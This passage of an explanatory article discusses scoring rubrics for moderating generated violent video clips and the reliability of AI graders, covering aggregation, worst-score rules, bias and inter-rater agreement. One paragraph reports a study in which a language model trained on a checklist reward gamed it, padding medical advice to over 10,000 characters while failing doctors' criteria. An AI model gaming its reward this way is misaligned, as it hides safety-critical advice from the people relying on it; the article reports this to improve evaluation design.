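The campaign film's scores for detail and tone would both restrict it to adults, but its purpose relaxes that to "allow". This matters because the campaign most needs to reach teenagers. The words stay on screen throughout, so someone reposting the clip can't remove the message by cutting the last second.

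A list of banned subjects would do worse on these clips. A ban on showing knives would correctly block the knife display, but it would also wrongly block the duel and the campaign film and miss the news report, which has no knife in it. A ban on graphic injury would wrongly block the campaign film and miss both the news report and the knife display, so it would be right only in allowing the duel.

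### Why the rubric doesn't add up the scores

The duel and the fake news report both total 4, so no cut-off on the total can allow one and refuse the other. The knife display and the campaign film both total 5. Subtracting the points for purpose would separate that pair, but it wouldn't help with the news report.

Giving realism more weight would replace this problem with another. If realism counted three times, the fake news report would total 10 and the duel would stay at 4. An obviously staged horror clip with 1 for realism and 2 for everything else would total 11. Any cut-off low enough to block the fake report would also block the horror clip, although adults could reasonably watch it.

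The problem gets worse if a company trains its generator to earn a high total, which is how Tong and colleagues intended developers to use their video scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model this way to give medical advice. Its score on the checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to earn easy points while making the important advice hard to find. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

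The researchers kept the criteria word for word but grouped them so that every criterion in a group had to hold, and the model recovered a third of the loss. Their full method did somewhat better, but the model still scored below its untrained version on the doctors' criteria.

Other researchers let a grave failure override the total score. In *GAPS* (2025), a test of medical AI, one critical error reduces the score to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no credit to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

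*PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a milder version to generated video. It scores videos from 1 to 5 on how well they obey everyday physics, and the worst failure sets the maximum score. If one solid object passes through another, the video gets a 1 however well it handles everything else. Each further serious failure takes off another point.

Under a rule based on the worst score, one mistaken score can decide the outcome. If a grader wrongly gives a restrictive score 5 per cent of the time on each of five items, and the errors are independent, about 23 per cent of harmless clips will get at least one such score. A company could require a second opinion before a lone high score restricts a clip. The rule also doesn't account for cumulative impact, so a clip with four 2s may get the same outcome as a clip with one. A deduction like the one in *PhyRubric* would partly fix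 this.

### When an AI model does the scoring

A company with a million clips a day would need an AI model to do most of the scoring. The model could give each clip one overall score or answer each rubric item separately. Most of the research on this choice is about essays and chatbot answers, so it offers limited guidance on video.

Separate items don't always produce better scores. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared them with overall scores, using GPT-4o and a Llama model. When GPT-4o judged how well answers followed instructions, its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with people's. With a list of yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.46 when each question was sent in a separate request and only 0.17 when they were sent together. Both models are now old, but it's easy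 to check whether a newer one does better with separate requests.

Separate requests can also reduce the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every score. A model with a negative impression of the knife display might give it 2 for injury detail, even though nobody bleeds. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that separate requests roughly halved this effect for six cheaper models grading Brazilian school essays.

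The best reason to score items separately is that a company can then find out which judgement was wrong. Chen's team wrote each checklist before anyone had seen the videos and tied every verdict to a moment in the video. Their AI annotator skimmed each video, then looked more closely at the parts it needed, because evenly spaced frames can miss brief events. Such frames could also miss a knife that appears for a fifth of a second. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that AI graders agreed less with human scores when they didn't have to cite evidence.

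AI graders can do well on individual items. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that replacing one human rater with a model did not lower agreement on 91 of 103 criteria for student answers. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), human and AI graders gave identical scores on 91.8 per cent of 1,080 items, each scored from 0 to 2. When they disagreed, the model had usually given full marks for a criterion that people thought was only partly met. The same error could let a gory clip through because its maker had added a slogan.

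The 0-to-3 scale may be a mistake. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between AI and human graders was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no answers than with three levels. Some of that gain is automatic, because two answers leave fewer ways to disagree than three. In this rubric, the difference between 0 and 1 never changes the outcome, so for each of the first five items a company could instead ask two yes-or-no questions, whether the clip reaches 2 and whether it reaches 3.

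If the company keeps the scale, it should show the model the scores in varying orders. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the options on five-point scales, so that an unbiased model would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. On one set of news summaries, one model chose the last option 31 per cent of the time, while another preferred the first. Averaging over different orders helped some models, and for those, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

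Models also differ greatly in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli had 12 models score the same 977 essays on a 1,000-point scale, and the harshest averaged 219 points below the most lenient. A correlation can't detect this, because a grader who takes 100 points off every essay still ranks them in the same order. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. In a rubric with cut-offs, a harsh model would turn many 1s into 2s and restrict clips that another model would allow.

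Asking several models may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper model that only chooses among fixed answers. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. On graded scales, the models also agreed with each other more than with human labels. If three models all clear a clip, they may therefore have made the same mistake.

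### Finding the item that raters read differently

Before using the rubric, the company should have two trained people grade the same 100 clips independently. Suppose both allow the same 70 clips and restrict the same 15. Of the remaining 15, only the first rater allows 8 and only the second allows 7. They agree on 85 per cent of the clips.

The first rater allows 78 clips in all and the second allows 77, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.78 × 0.77 + 0.22 × 0.23, or about 0.651. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.57. The problem is also clear without the formula, because the raters agreed on only half of the 30 clips that at least one of them restricted.

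With only 100 clips, the true value of this kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.77. The result also depends on how one defines chance agreement, and Gwet's AC1, another common measure, gives 0.77 for the same clips. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports both measures because its graders gave one answer much more often than the other. A company should also report the four counts, so that anyone can calculate either measure.

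To find the weak item, the company can copy one rater's score for a single item onto the other's sheet for each of the 15 disputed clips. If the two outcomes then match, that item caused the dispute. Suppose tone accounts for nine disputes, glamorisation for four and detail for two.

Someone then has to watch the nine clips. Most may be sad but not cruel, like one of a girl crying beside a hospital bed. One rater gave it 2 for sustained distress, while the other gave it 1 because nobody in it was cruel. Both scores are reasonable, because the rubric combines bleakness and cruelty in one item. It should score them separately, with an example clip for each level. In Huynh's study of essay grading, adding examples and context usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to the human ones, though the results for Llama were mixed.

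If this change settled all nine disputes, five as "allow" and four as "restrict", and the other six split evenly, agreement would rise to 94 per cent and kappa to about 0.83. The company should measure this on new clips, because the raters will remember the old ones.

Raters can also agree more without making better decisions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five AI graders disagreed most. For news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other rose by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. In two other tests, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

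A company therefore also needs clips labelled by the people responsible for the policy. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends counting how often a grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails each line of a checklist. If the grader keeps giving sad clips high scores for cruelty, for example, the company knows which line to rewrite.

Dropping the disputed items would be easier, but they may be the ones that matter most. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports that agreement with human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743 after researchers filtered out items on which AI graders disagreed. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), however, two AI graders agreed most on the most concrete criterion and least on the most general one, so glamorisation would probably be among the first items dropped. Without that item, the knife display would score no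 more than 1 on any other, and the rubric would allow it in every feed.

The company must also repeat the test whenever it changes the AI model. All five version changes that Sunkavalli studied shifted the scores, one of them by 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the shifts. The smallest shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.
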